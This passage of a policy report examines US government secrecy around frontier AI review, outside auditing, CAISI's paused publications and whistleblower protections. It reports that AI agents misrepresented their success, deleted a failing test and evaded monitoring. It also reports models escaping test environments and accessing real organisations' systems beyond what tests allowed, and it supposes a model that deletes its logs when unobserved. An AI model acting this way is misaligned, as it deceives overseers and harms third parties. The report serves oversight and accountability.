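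The draft order is also the only record the government offered on its legal authority for the framework and Gold Eagle. This suggests, but does not prove, that the agencies have no separate final legal opinion on the review.

Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions in the documents it reviewed for its report of November 6.

### What the exemptions cover

The Freedom of Information Act requires agencies to release records unless one of nine exemptions applies. Exemption 1, the only one that depends on classification, protects information that officials have properly classified under an executive order. The letter claims that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". That wording does not exactly match any of the three classification levels, so it does not show which one the government has in mind.

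The claim seems to conflict with what the White House official said in August, and with the order, which calls for classified benchmarking but never describes the framework as classified. Protect Democracy also points out that the government had shown the framework to private companies. The official may have been careless, some passages may repeat the classified threshold, or someone may have classified the document later. Officials can classify a document after someone requests it, but only document by document and under a senior official's direction.

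Exemption 3 applies when another statute forbids disclosure. The government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information about cyber threats that companies share with it. The Act could plausibly cover some of what a company submits, but it is less clear how it covers a framework that the government wrote. Courts analyse Exemptions 1 and 3 separately, according to a case summary from the Justice Department (2025), so the government could lose on classification under Exemption 1 and still keep the text secret.

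Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government obtained from outside. A customer list is a standard example, and the exemption is probably the government's strongest ground for withholding the partner emails. It would be a weaker ground for withholding the criteria officials use to approve a partner, because those are not the company's information.

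Exemption 5 protects privileged communications within the government. The letter cites three privileges, covering the President's communications, lawyers' advice and deliberations before a decision. The privilege for deliberations fits the draft order well but not the framework, which is a finished document that companies have already agreed to. The President's privilege, however, can extend to final documents.

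Agencies must also release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. In August, Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) asked them to explain in detail any case where they thought this was impossible. The letter says that nothing in the 60 pages can be separated. This is hard to believe of the framework, because its outline is already public in the executive order, including the 30-day period and the role of trusted partners. A judge can settle the matter by reading the seven pages in private.

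### What exactly is secret?

The review combines technical content, findings about models, and rules and decisions, and the government has kept some of each secret. In August, *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) distinguished the classified benchmarks and thresholds from the framework, which was unclassified but unpublished. The October letter made that distinction less clear.

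| What outsiders cannot see | Kind of secret | Its status |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's test tasks | Technical content | Classified |
| Results for each model | Findings | Officials decide whether to share them |
| The threshold for a covered model | Rule | Classified |
| The framework's text | Rule | "Unclassified" in August; withheld in October, partly as classified |
| The trusted partners | Decision | Withheld, partly as classified and partly as commercial information |
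| The legal authority | Rule | Withheld as privileged |

Secrecy is easiest to justify for the test tasks, since some may contain working exploits or describe unpatched flaws.

Some results are more sensitive than others. A finding that a model can take over a particular water company's control system would help an attacker choose a target, but a finding that the model exceeded the threshold would not help much. The order allows officials to share results with researchers, so its drafters evidently did not think that every result had to stay inside the government. CAISI, NIST's AI testing centre, has stopped publishing reports, so the public cannot rely on another federal tester for the results that the review withholds.

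Most of the remaining items are rules and decisions, which would be of little use to a hacker. Details of how the government stores a model would help a thief, which is a reason to black out any passages in the framework that include them. The names of trusted partners are harder to publish, because a thief could use them to find organisations that hold an unreleased model. The government could still publish the criteria for choosing partners, or the names once the model is on general release.

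### The case for a hidden threshold

The order does not explain why the benchmarking must be classified, but there is a reasonable case for secrecy. A developer who knew the tests and the passing mark could train a model to score just below it and avoid a month's delay. Foreign intelligence services could learn which hacking abilities the NSA considers beyond the reach of current defences. The government can also change a secret threshold quickly. Ropes & Gray note that the criteria will bypass the public notice and comment that normally accompany federal standards. That process often takes months, and a cyber threshold could be out of date by the end of it.

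This fits the administration's general approach. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross has warned against overregulating AI and called for closer collaboration with industry (Starks, 2026, *National cyber director*). Companies may speak more freely about their models' weaknesses if they know that competitors and journalists won't hear what they say.

The argument about gaming the test has a flaw, however, because developers can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. A company that asks about several versions will gradually learn where the threshold lies, so secrecy works best against people who cannot ask. Secrecy creates a different problem for smaller developers, since Ropes & Gray warn that a company may not know in advance whether its model will be covered.

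The government could also keep the tasks secret and describe the threshold in words, for example as the ability to break into a well-defended company network without human help. Adversaries would learn little about the tests from such a description, but Congress would know roughly what the government considers dangerous, and outside experts could argue that the bar is too high or too low.

When a company releases a new model and the government says nothing, outsiders currently cannot tell what happened. The model may have scored below the threshold, or the company may never have submitted it. The government may have reviewed it and found nothing, or found something serious and failed to persuade the company to delay the release. These possibilities call for very different responses from legislators.

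### Is the review really voluntary?

The review is voluntary on paper. The order sets no penalty for staying out and disclaims any authority to license models. The Congressional Research Service considers this a weakness because it leaves gaps if a major developer declines to take part. The review also exempts open models, so a developer can avoid it by giving its weights to everyone, including criminals, which would be a strange exemption in a licensing system.

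Critics reply that the paper matters less than what happened in June. Commerce made Anthropic withdraw two models, and later let selected partners use one of them before anybody else. At about the same time, OpenAI limited its new models to government-vetted partners because the government asked it to, without any public order. A company that saw this would have good reason to cooperate with a voluntary review. A source told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026) that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

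Adam Conner, writing in Lawfare, describes a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Protect Democracy's complaint calls it a "secret de facto regulatory regime". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Ropes & Gray expects subtler pressure, with a voluntary framework that most large companies join becoming the standard for judging the rest.

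Some of the criticism goes further than the evidence. Allen (2026) writes for Protect Democracy, in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release their products. The June episodes show that officials can stop or slow a release when they want to. They do not show that officials have used the framework to do it, since Commerce acted under export-control law and the framework was not finished until the end of July. The partner emails are better evidence because they show the government clearing named organisations to receive a model. This looks like a permit for early access, even if general release needs no permission.

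If the review does amount to licensing, the companies have fewer protections than a licensing law would normally give them, such as stated criteria, reasons for a refusal and an appeal. Under the present arrangement, an official can ask a company to wait and the company can agree, so there may be no formal decision. Protect Democracy argues that courts need an identifiable action to review.

The best test of whether the review is voluntary would be whether officials left alone a company that declined it and released a powerful closed model anyway. But while participation is secret, outsiders might not know that a company had declined, and if it then received a letter like the one to Anthropic, they might not be able to connect the letter to the refusal.

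## What happens to outside testing and published safety findings?

A model that hides its goals may behave perfectly during a test, so outside testers looking for misalignment also need evidence from inside the company. Companies and governments often want to keep that evidence secret.

### What a tester needs to see

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe the access that auditors of AI companies should have. For detecting misalignment, the most useful items on their list are probably these:

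- Internal models. A tester needs several versions of a model, including one without safeguards, and the models that only the company's staff use. Someone who tests only the best-known product may correctly find that it behaves well and still miss a more dangerous model elsewhere in the company.
- Training details. If a company trained a model on something close to the test, a good score shows very little. Training logs and data let the tester check for this.
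- Monitoring records. Companies monitor what their models do, often with another AI model. The records show how often a model misbehaves in real work, and spot checks can show how often the monitor misses it.
- Incident logs. One serious failure in real use may tell a tester more than thousands of clean test results.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues through eight claims that the risk from its models being misaligned is low. One claim depends partly on the specific processes Anthropic used to train the models, and others depend on its monitoring of internal use. Someone who has only the public model can't check the training processes or the monitoring.

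### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs). Auditors at higher levels see more, so they can rule out more.

| Level | What the auditor gets | What the audit can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months with several versions of one system, plus a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Undisclosed models, and any deliberate concealment |
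| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months, with samples of training logs, records of past incidents, internal safety documents and staff interviews | Sloppy practice and cherry-picked results | Problems outside the samples, and long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Years of full access to all models and training data, with authority to examine any decision | Most concealment, and large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
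| AAL-4, very high | Continuous access, with unannounced inspections and tamper-evident records | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

A January 2026 paper estimated that companies could already manage AAL-1 and might manage AAL-2 by mid-2026. It estimated that AAL-3 and AAL-4 might become possible during 2027 with heavy investment in the technology. AAL-4 might also require auditors with security clearances.

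AAL-1 is a poor way to look for misalignment because the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value and may not get the model to show everything it can do. At AAL-2, auditors start to look inside the model for signs of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Even AAL-3 would not prove that a model is aligned, because the best available alignment techniques may have unknown weaknesses.

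The government's review under Executive Order 14409 gives officials up to 30 days with a model, about the length of an AAL-1 audit. Officials may see more in that time than an AAL-1 auditor would, but 30 days is too short for the work Brundage and colleagues expect at AAL-2.

### Which evidence secrecy removes

Training details are what companies have the strongest commercial reason to hide, because competitors could copy them. Classification is more likely to hide what happens when the government itself uses a model. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies make versions for particular customers, including government agencies, which may have different safeguards. If an agency runs its version on a classified network, monitoring records and incident logs will probably be classified too. An auditor without a clearance could then examine everything else in the company and still know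 nothing about how the model behaves in military or intelligence work, where a failure might do the most harm.

Secrecy can also take away one of an auditor's few means of pressure. Brundage and colleagues recommend that when a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst, as financial auditors do. This is difficult when the company cites national security, because the refusal may be justified and the facts that would show this may also be secret.

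Outsiders can still learn something without the company's help or permission. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions in which people used AI agents to write software. The sessions came from a public dataset and from the traffic of Zhang's organisation, Transluce. In about 2% of them, the agent seriously misrepresented its success, and in about 2% it seriously evaded monitoring. One agent deleted a software test it had failed to convert and then said it had converted the tests. However, this kind of study can cover only models that people outside the company already use.

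### The halt to CAISI's reports

CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, works with companies to test frontier models before release and used to share information about the models with the public. In June 2026, a week after the President signed the executive order, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the *Journal*'s story, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of those officials.

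The pause was supposed to last while the government implemented the order. It came as officials grew more worried that people could use models such as Mythos to launch cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The centre was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies. All of this comes from unnamed sources, and a White House spokeswoman told the *Journal* only that many agencies were contributing to the President's AI agenda.

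Concern about misuse is a good reason to withhold a report that explains how to get past a model's safeguards, but a much weaker reason to withhold one on whether a model deceives its users. The other reason, that the government was still implementing the order, should have stopped applying in August, when officials finished the framework.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in May the Commerce Department had already removed, without explanation, a section of its website about the centre's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. Transformer also reports that the centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model a few days before the June letter took it offline, but that the results had little influence on the decision. If the centre had published those results, outsiders could have judged whether they supported the letter.

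Members of Congress from both parties objected, though neither of the two main letters was about misalignment in American models. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and the President's science adviser on June 30. He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the centre's public work on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He supported the NSA's role in testing and asked only that the centre publish "to the extent possible".

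Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained in an August 13 letter to the Commerce Secretary that the centre no longer reported on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). The administration's own AI Action Plan had told the centre to study this and publish the results where appropriate. Khanna also asked for the specific justification for blocking the reports by September 1.

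### What the centre has published since June

The halt turned out to be narrower than some news reports suggest. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, stated that the centre had stopped publishing its research. But the list of publications kept by NIST, the centre's parent institute, includes several from after June:

- assessments of three Chinese models, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3
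- a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra ability that AI gives its users
- a guide to preparing for incidents while training and testing AI

None of the assessments since June covers a closed American model. The centre has published on models before their release. In 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it announced a joint pre-deployment test with its British counterpart.

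The list also cannot show how many American models the centre has tested, because it includes only what the centre made public.

The newer reports cover a limited range of subjects. CAISI says its GLM-5.2 report covers the model's capabilities, security and safeguards. NIST (2026) adds that GLM-5.2 may resist attacks on its safeguards better than other Chinese open models, but that anyone who runs the model on their own computers can bypass those safeguards. The Kimi K3 assessment, by CAISI and the British institute, is about hacking ability. A report on propaganda, the subject Khanna says disappeared, would have come closer to examining whose goals a model serves.

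The centre has ordinary reasons for publishing on Chinese models first. Anyone can download and test them, so a report reveals little that an attacker could not find out. The centre also owes their developers no confidentiality, whereas American companies submit their models voluntarily and may expect discretion in return. As a result, Americans now get more safety information from their government about Chinese models than about American ones.

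The centre has other problems besides secrecy. It has had no permanent director since July and gets $10 million a year from Congress. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that one AAL-2 audit might cost $1 million or more, so the centre could afford at most about ten a year if it did nothing else. The AP story also reports that officials recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this will let politics influence the findings, while others hope it will bring the centre more attention and money.

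### The British institute publishes more

The UK AI Security Institute does similar work to the American centre and also has no direct power to regulate companies. According to Transformer, it has almost six times the centre's funding and more than three times its staff. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's report on Mythos and Fable both credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities, but neither credits the American centre with any. The funding gap may explain much of this difference.

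The institute also publishes findings about closed American models. On August 4 it reported that Mythos 5 had misbehaved during a test of its hacking ability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 test runs, the model went beyond what the test allowed, and its actions affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately left the model connected to the internet, as was its normal practice then, so its report embarrassed the institute as well as Anthropic. On October 23 the company and the institute each published a further analysis, so readers could compare the two accounts.

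In December, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) drew on pre-release tests of models and found that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. People outside a company need findings like this to judge whether its safeguards will keep working.

The institute has close ties to the security services. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and in September 2025 it appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, as interim director. Its record suggests that an organisation can work with intelligence agencies and still publish findings about how models behave. But the institute depends on American companies for access. The June letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national, so a similar order that lasted longer might have prevented the British tests.

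### What METR learned from private evidence

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, provides the best evidence of how access affects outside review. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by three METR staff (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), assessed the company's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and did not test any models for the review. Anthropic could veto or redact what they wrote, but it made no redactions, and they changed none of their conclusions.

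The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on its safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also read examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

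Anthropic withheld the examples as confidential company information, and no government had classified them, so the episode is only indirect evidence about national-security secrecy. Classification would probably have restricted access more, because Anthropic chose to show METR the examples, and a company cannot show classified material to people without clearances.

Something similar happened a few weeks later, when METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic publicly reported a significant speed-up from AI that was less than a doubling. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below twofold and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the main indicators implied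 a speed-up of 1.97 times.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In both reviews, the private evidence made the margin of safety look smaller without changing the overall verdict. Two reviews of one company cannot show that private evidence usually has this effect.

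METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information that could help other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, so readers know that important evidence is missing but cannot examine it. Redactions seem to have mattered less in an earlier METR study involving Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that, except in a few places it marks, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions.

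Arrangements like these require the public to trust the evaluator. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks the public should not. Some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, some of whom share a building with METR, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it gives METR. Anthropic's chief executive promised in September to give outside evaluators the kind of ongoing access an employee has, but Gyges doubts that this would make them anything like bank regulators. These worries about independence are fair, but METR did publish conclusions that were uncomfortable for Anthropic.

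Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evidence about AI risk should be public, so that researchers can debate it and work out standards. An auditor can verify a company's accounts in private because accountants agree on how to keep them. There is not yet an agreed way to measure whether an AI might try to escape human control, and a good score may only mean that training taught the model to game the test. Making every evaluator independent would not solve this problem. Brundage and colleagues are more willing to rely on confidential audits, because they think many details should stay secret and need an expert to interpret them. Confidential audits seem good enough for well-understood questions, such as whether a company followed its own release procedure, but Cotra has the better argument on misalignment, at least until there are reliable tests.

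### How the 2026 incidents came to light

In the summer of 2026, companies, a foreign government and independent researchers publicly disclosed several cases in which AI models had left their test environments or reached systems they were not supposed to access.

The most serious was the July attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face. METR published an investigation of it in August.

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own. In each case, its models gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems during a test they had been told was a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found the incidents by using AI to search about 141,000 records of tests in which a model might have had internet access.

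The search missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found in August while collecting records to share with METR. The company then searched roughly 481 million records and found no other cases as serious. It notified everyone affected and published its account on September 9.

The fourth incident is good evidence that outside testing is useful. METR did not find it, but METR's request led Anthropic to check records that the first search had missed. Nobody had hidden the incident, so even an honest company may not know what is in its own logs.

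The British institute disclosed its Mythos 5 incident on August 4. Later that month, an outside researcher reported that Kimi K3 had escaped a test environment and reached the open internet, as Khanna's letter recounts. The researcher could study the model independently because its developer had released the weights.

The American government is not on this list. Its officials may have learned of some incidents early. On August 5, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the White House and AI companies were secretly working on safety measures.

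The known cases are probably unrepresentative. Most affected somebody outside the company, who might have noticed or had to be told, so failures that harm only a developer's own work are less likely to become public.

### What California lets companies redact

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. A developer may redact what it must to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

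Under SB 53, the company decides what national security requires it to redact. The information does not have to be classified, and no official has to approve the redaction first. Separately, the company can leave out classified test results because federal law forbids it to publish them. The duty to explain redactions is useful but weaker than METR's agreement with Anthropic, which lets an independent reader tell the public whether the missing text matters, while SB 53 gives the public only the company's description.

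Other reports under SB 53 never become public in full. Developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally, and they must generally report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. The law exempts the summaries and incident reports from public records requests, although the office is due to publish anonymised annual summaries of the incidents from 2027. The definition of an incident is narrow. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Some of the summer's incidents might not have qualified.

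### Which findings would help an attacker?

Worries about misuse apply much more to some safety findings, such as a working method for defeating a safeguard, than to others. An attacker can do almost nothing with the finding that Mythos 5 broke the rules in nine of 43 runs, or that coding agents seriously misreport their success in about 2% of sessions, but both findings are important for users and legislators to know.

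A finding about weak safeguards is somewhat risky to publish, because a criminal could use it to choose a model. According to Khanna's letter, the American and British testers reported in July that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits. Officials allowed that report, which makes it harder to argue that an equally general finding about a closed American model would be too dangerous to publish. An attacker would learn somewhat more from a report on a closed model, because closed models are harder to test without the company noticing. But the company can fix or withdraw a closed model, while nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

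Findings about a model's honesty or goals can be sensitive too. If an army uses a model that disobeys orders under certain conditions, an enemy who learns the conditions could try to create them. A precise account of what a monitoring system misses could help a hacker who has taken over the model. Future models might also learn to avoid detection if the account ends up in their training data. In most of these cases, testers could withhold the exact conditions and still publish how often the failure occurs and how serious it is.

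Anthropic removed evidence from METR's November assessment to avoid helping its competitors. A government that believes it is in a race with China could use the same reasoning to classify findings about how fast AI research is going, even if those findings would be useless to an attacker.

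## Can people inside a secret project still report dangers?

Suppose an engineer notices that a new AI model behaves well in safety tests but deletes its activity logs whenever it seems not to detect a test. The engineer tells a manager, who decides to continue the project. The engineer's legal options then depend mainly on who the employer is and whether the logs are classified.

### In an ordinary AI company

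If a frontier developer is in California, the state Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) bars it from punishing a "covered employee" for taking a concern to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with the authority to investigate or fix the problem. The developer also cannot use a nondisclosure agreement to block these reports.

The engineer needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53's transparency rules, for example by making a misleading statement about how it manages such risks.

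Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. They must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and share reports every quarter with officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses.

If the company fires the engineer, the engineer can sue and has to show only that the report contributed to the firing. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired the engineer anyway. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues.

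These are useful protections, but LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research group, finds several gaps:

- A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. This might include anyone who works on information security, or only a few people on the safety team. Other employees can report violations of the law, but not a catastrophic risk that breaks no law.
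- A catastrophic risk must threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It is hard to know whether deleted logs point to anything that large.
- Contractors have no protection, although companies often hire them to test models. An analysis by the California Assembly lists their removal among the amendments to the bill.
- The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, compared with up to $1 million for breaking other parts of SB 53.
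- The Attorney General has no clear mandate to act if the company has broken no law, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks.

The engineer could lose a lot of money as well as a job. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write that when Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after the press reported it.

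A company can also ignore a warning without punishing the engineer who raised it. Months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, two employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) attributes this account to a letter by House Democrats that cites *The New York Times*.

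### The proposed federal law

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect private-sector AI whistleblowers nationwide. Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced the bill in May 2025 (U.S. Congress, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025), and it was still in committee in June 2026 (Legisletter, *S. 1792*).

Under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, an engineer could take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their employer, and could get their job back with double back pay if the company retaliated. The danger would have to be "substantial and specific", but it would not have to threaten 50 people or involve breaking any law. Senator Chuck Grassley, the bill's sponsor, argues in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that companies' severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage employees from coming forward.

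In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues note that the amendment would also cover contractors. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the bill passed by the House with a Senate committee's version, which suggests that the full Senate had not yet passed its own by mid-October. Congress could still drop the amendment before a final vote.

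Even if Congress passes these protections, they may not help an engineer when nobody in authority listens. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, wants the bill to also protect public disclosure when other routes have failed or a serious danger is imminent.

### In a company with a classified contract

Now suppose the company adapts the model for the Defense Department, and the model deletes its logs on a classified network. The engineer has a clearance, but the California Attorney General's staff probably have neither a clearance for the project nor a need to know about it. The same may be true of the company's safety team. The engineer could commit a crime by giving either group details that would have been lawful to share in the first setting.

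California's SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body, and it excludes the "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. The company could argue that this exclusion covers whatever the military lawfully does with the model. The engineer could reply that the defect came from the company's training. It is unclear which argument would succeed, and that uncertainty may discourage the engineer from reporting.

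A company that joins the government's review of frontier models might also claim that its confidentiality agreement is a federal contract that overrides SB 53. Most employees could not check that claim because the review's framework is still secret.

Section 4701 of title 10 of the US Code gives some protection to employees of defence contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, gross mismanagement of a contract, or a related violation of law. They may report to a member of Congress, an inspector general (an official who investigates an agency from within), the Government Accountability Office, the officials who oversee the contract, the Justice Department, or a company manager responsible for investigating misconduct. An employee who suffers retaliation must first complain to the inspector general, and can go to court if the department refuses to help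 or takes too long.

Under this law, the danger does not have to threaten 50 people, so the engineer is better protected in this respect than under SB 53. But the law creates no new right to disclose classified information. The safest place to report is probably the Defense Department's inspector general, whose office has investigators with security clearances.

The law also does not protect a report about an intelligence agency's activities, or about something the engineer discovered while working on a contract for one. The National Security Agency is part of the Defense Department, but it is also an intelligence agency, so an engineer on an NSA contract would have to rely on the weaker rules for intelligence staff.

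### In a government programme

In the third setting, the engineer works for the NSA itself. The Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers most federal employees, excludes the NSA, the CIA and other intelligence agencies. The main route to Congress is the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998:

1. The engineer reports an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, either the agency's own or the one for the whole intelligence community.
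2. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the report seems credible.
3. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the head of the agency, who has seven days to pass it to the House and Senate intelligence committees.
4. If the inspector general does not find it credible, or does not pass it on accurately, the engineer may contact the committees directly, after giving notice and getting instructions on how to do so securely.

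An urgent concern can be a serious problem, abuse, violation of law or deficiency in an intelligence activity, but not a difference of opinion about public policy. A report that a model deletes its logs would probably qualify if the agency uses the model for intelligence work. A warning that the whole project is moving too fast to be safe might not qualify, although it could be more important.

The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 did not forbid retaliation. President Obama forbade it by directive in 2012, and Congress put similar protections into law in 2014. In 2018 Congress extended them to intelligence contractors. Edward Snowden was a contractor when he disclosed surveillance programmes in 2013. An employee who suffers retaliation can complain to an inspector general and then ask a panel of three inspectors general to review the case. The employee cannot normally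 sue, so the executive branch judges whether its own agency retaliated.

### What happens outside the official route

An engineer who gives classified evidence to a journalist or an outside researcher risks prosecution under the Espionage Act of 1917. The act makes it a crime to deliberately pass information "relating to the national defense" to someone not entitled to receive it. Each offence carries up to ten years in prison. Courts have not accepted the defence that a disclosure served the public interest, so a jury may never consider the danger the engineer revealed.

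Prosecutors would still have to show that the information concerned national defence. That would be easy if the model plans military operations, but harder if the engineer said only that a commercial chatbot sometimes deceives its testers.

People who leave secret work often remain under prepublication review, which requires them to show the government what they write before anyone else sees it. NSA and CIA staff, and many others with access to the most sensitive intelligence, accept this duty for life. In 1977, Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. The government did not claim in court that the book contained classified information, but the Supreme Court ruled in *Snepp v. United States* (1980) that the government could take everything he earned from it. In 2021, a federal appeals court rejected a challenge to the review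 system by five former officials.

Reviewers are supposed to remove only classified information. But an engineer who wants to warn about a general weakness in AI monitoring would have to wait for their answer, and companies may replace the model in the meantime.

An agency can also revoke the engineer's clearance, which usually ends a career in secret work. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), a labourer at a submarine base lost his job after the Navy denied him a clearance. The Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review whether the denial was justified. Courts have since applied this reasoning widely, but they can still check whether an agency followed its own procedures and may hear some constitutional claims.

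Congress has forbidden agencies to revoke a security clearance in retaliation for a lawful report, but an employee who loses a clearance must generally appeal within the executive branch. An agency that wants to punish a whistleblower therefore has a strong reason to call the matter a security problem.

### Two people who used the official route

In 2002 three former NSA officials and a congressional staff member complained to the Defense Department's inspector general that the NSA was wasting money on Trailblazer, a programme for analysing communications. Thomas Drake, a senior NSA official, gave the investigators evidence. The inspector general's secret 2004 report largely supported the complaint, and the NSA later abandoned Trailblazer.

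In 2007 the FBI searched the homes of Drake and the people who had complained, while looking for the source of a newspaper story about a different programme. Prosecutors charged Drake under the Espionage Act in 2010 with keeping classified documents. The case collapsed the next year. He pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour and got probation, but he had lost his career. John Crane, an official in the inspector general's office, later alleged that colleagues had given Drake's name to the Justice Department. Drake had also talked to a reporter, so his use of the official route may not have been what got him into trouble.

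The second case had a better result. In August 2019 an intelligence officer complained to the intelligence community's inspector general, Michael Atkinson, that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate a political rival. Atkinson found the complaint credible and urgent. The acting Director of National Intelligence withheld it from Congress because Justice Department lawyers advised that it did not concern an intelligence activity. Atkinson then told the intelligence committees that a complaint existed, without revealing its contents. After the press reported the dispute and the House opened an inquiry, the administration released the complaint. The House impeached Trump in December, and the Senate later acquitted him.

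The officer's report about the President reached Congress without the officer having to leak it. Trump fired Atkinson in April 2020. The legal objection to the complaint could come up again with AI, because a developer might insist that a flaw in its commercial model is unrelated to any intelligence activity. A complaint about AI would also be harder for legislators to judge. They could read a summary of the President's phone call, but they would need experts to tell them whether deleted logs are a sign of misalignment.

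### The OpenAI dismissals

In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company cited a "breach of trust", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. Without giving more detail, OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

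Press reports describe some of OpenAI's reasons. Constantin writes that the company reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that OpenAI suspected them of leaking model designs. The company may have been especially wary because police had recently arrested one of its engineers for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room.

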